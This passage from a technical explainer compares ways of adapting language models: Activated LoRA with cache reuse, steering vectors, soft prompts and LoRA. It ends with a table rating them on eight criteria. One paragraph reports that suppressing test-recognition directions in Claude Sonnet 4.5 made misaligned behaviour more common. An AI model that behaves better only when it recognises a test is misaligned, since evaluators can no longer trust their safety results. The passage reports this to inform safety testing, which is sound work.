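With 8,000 tokens in the cache and 20 new ones, ordinary LoRA has to process 8,020 tokens and Activated LoRA only 20. Attention computation, which grows with the number of token pairs, falls by a similar factor, from $8{,}020^2$ pairs, or about 64 million, to $8{,}000 \times 20$, or 160,000. In the Llama model, checking the same conversation with five ordinary LoRAs would also require five new caches of about a gigabyte each, while five Activated LoRAs would share the original cache and add a few megabytes each.

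Greenewald and colleagues tested Activated LoRA on seven models with up to 14 billion weights. Each model wrote a 256-token answer, and then one or five adapters wrote 16-token evaluations of it. The evaluations were 2 to 7 times faster with Activated LoRA when the prompt had 250 tokens, and up to 35 times faster with the longest prompts. The whole process sped up less because writing the original answer took the same time either way.

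Across 28 combinations of task and model, the median difference in accuracy between Activated LoRA and ordinary LoRA was zero, and the mean favoured ordinary LoRA by 0.6 points, but individual results varied widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, Activated LoRA scored 85% at classifying hate speech in Bengali, compared with 70% for ordinary LoRA, but 35% against 86% on a task that involved altering Hindi sentences. The test sets were small, so the average doesn't guarantee that the two methods will match on a particular task. Activated LoRA also sometimes needed a higher rank. Greenewald and colleagues think this is because ordinary LoRA can change the keys and values of earlier tokens and so prepare information for later ones.

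A steering vector can be introduced partway through a conversation without redesigning the method. If the operator adds it only to new tokens, the existing cache remains valid. Steering the earlier tokens too would require running them through the model again. A soft prompt can reuse the cache only if it comes after the existing text, as the input vectors of Radevski and colleagues do. If it is placed at the start, it changes the activations of every later token, so the old cache can't be reused.

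After an operator switches off a steering vector or an Activated LoRA, the cache entries it altered remain and can influence later answers. Replacing them takes a little extra computation, because the original model has to process the affected tokens again. The words themselves stay in the context and can still influence later answers.

### Access and control

Text prompting works through any chat interface, but steering needs access to the model's activations, so with most commercial models only the company that runs the model can do it. Soft prompts need access to the input embeddings, which a text interface doesn't offer either. LoRA is sometimes easier to obtain. Greenewald and colleagues note that several companies sell LoRA fine-tuning as a service, so a customer may be able to train a weight change without seeing the weights.

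Developers can steer their own models during safety tests. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. A written instruction would be a poor substitute, because telling a model that it is not being tested might make it more likely to respond as if it were.

The operator can also adjust a steering vector's strength continuously. The library could offer a formality slider that changes $\alpha$ from one message to the next, whereas an instruction can only change by whole words. LoRA allows a similar slider if the developer leaves it unmerged and multiplies $BA$ by a variable number, but a soft prompt has no obvious equivalent.

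Because steering happens at runtime, an outsider who inspects the model's weights will find no trace of it. Ostermann and colleagues warn that this complicates accountability by making it harder to establish what caused a particular answer. The same is true of hidden instructions, soft prompts and a LoRA kept in a separate file.

### Rating the methods on eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means they regularly report a limitation, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin. The ratings for trained steering rely almost entirely on evidence from ReFT, whose edits depend on the input, so they may not apply to trained steering vectors.

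| Criterion | Text prompting | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Soft prompts | LoRA | Computed vectors | Trained steering | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | − |
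| Composability | + | − | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + | + | + |

They describe the ratings as indicative, and some are questionable. Soft prompts get a plus for compute efficiency, but the only reason given is their small number of trained parameters, which is weak evidence of how much compute training takes. Trained steering gets a zero, although they describe its compute use as comparable to that of adapters, soft prompts and LoRA, which all get a plus. A trained vector in the middle of the model takes less compute to train than a soft prompt and takes up no context, so it should rate at least as well.

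The plus for computed vectors' reliability is also doubtful. Ostermann and colleagues count Tan and colleagues' mixed results on unfamiliar prompts against generalisation, but the reversals in that study also occurred on questions of the same kind as those used to compute the vectors. Ostermann and colleagues' definition of reliability includes similar results for similar inputs, so a zero would fit the evidence better.
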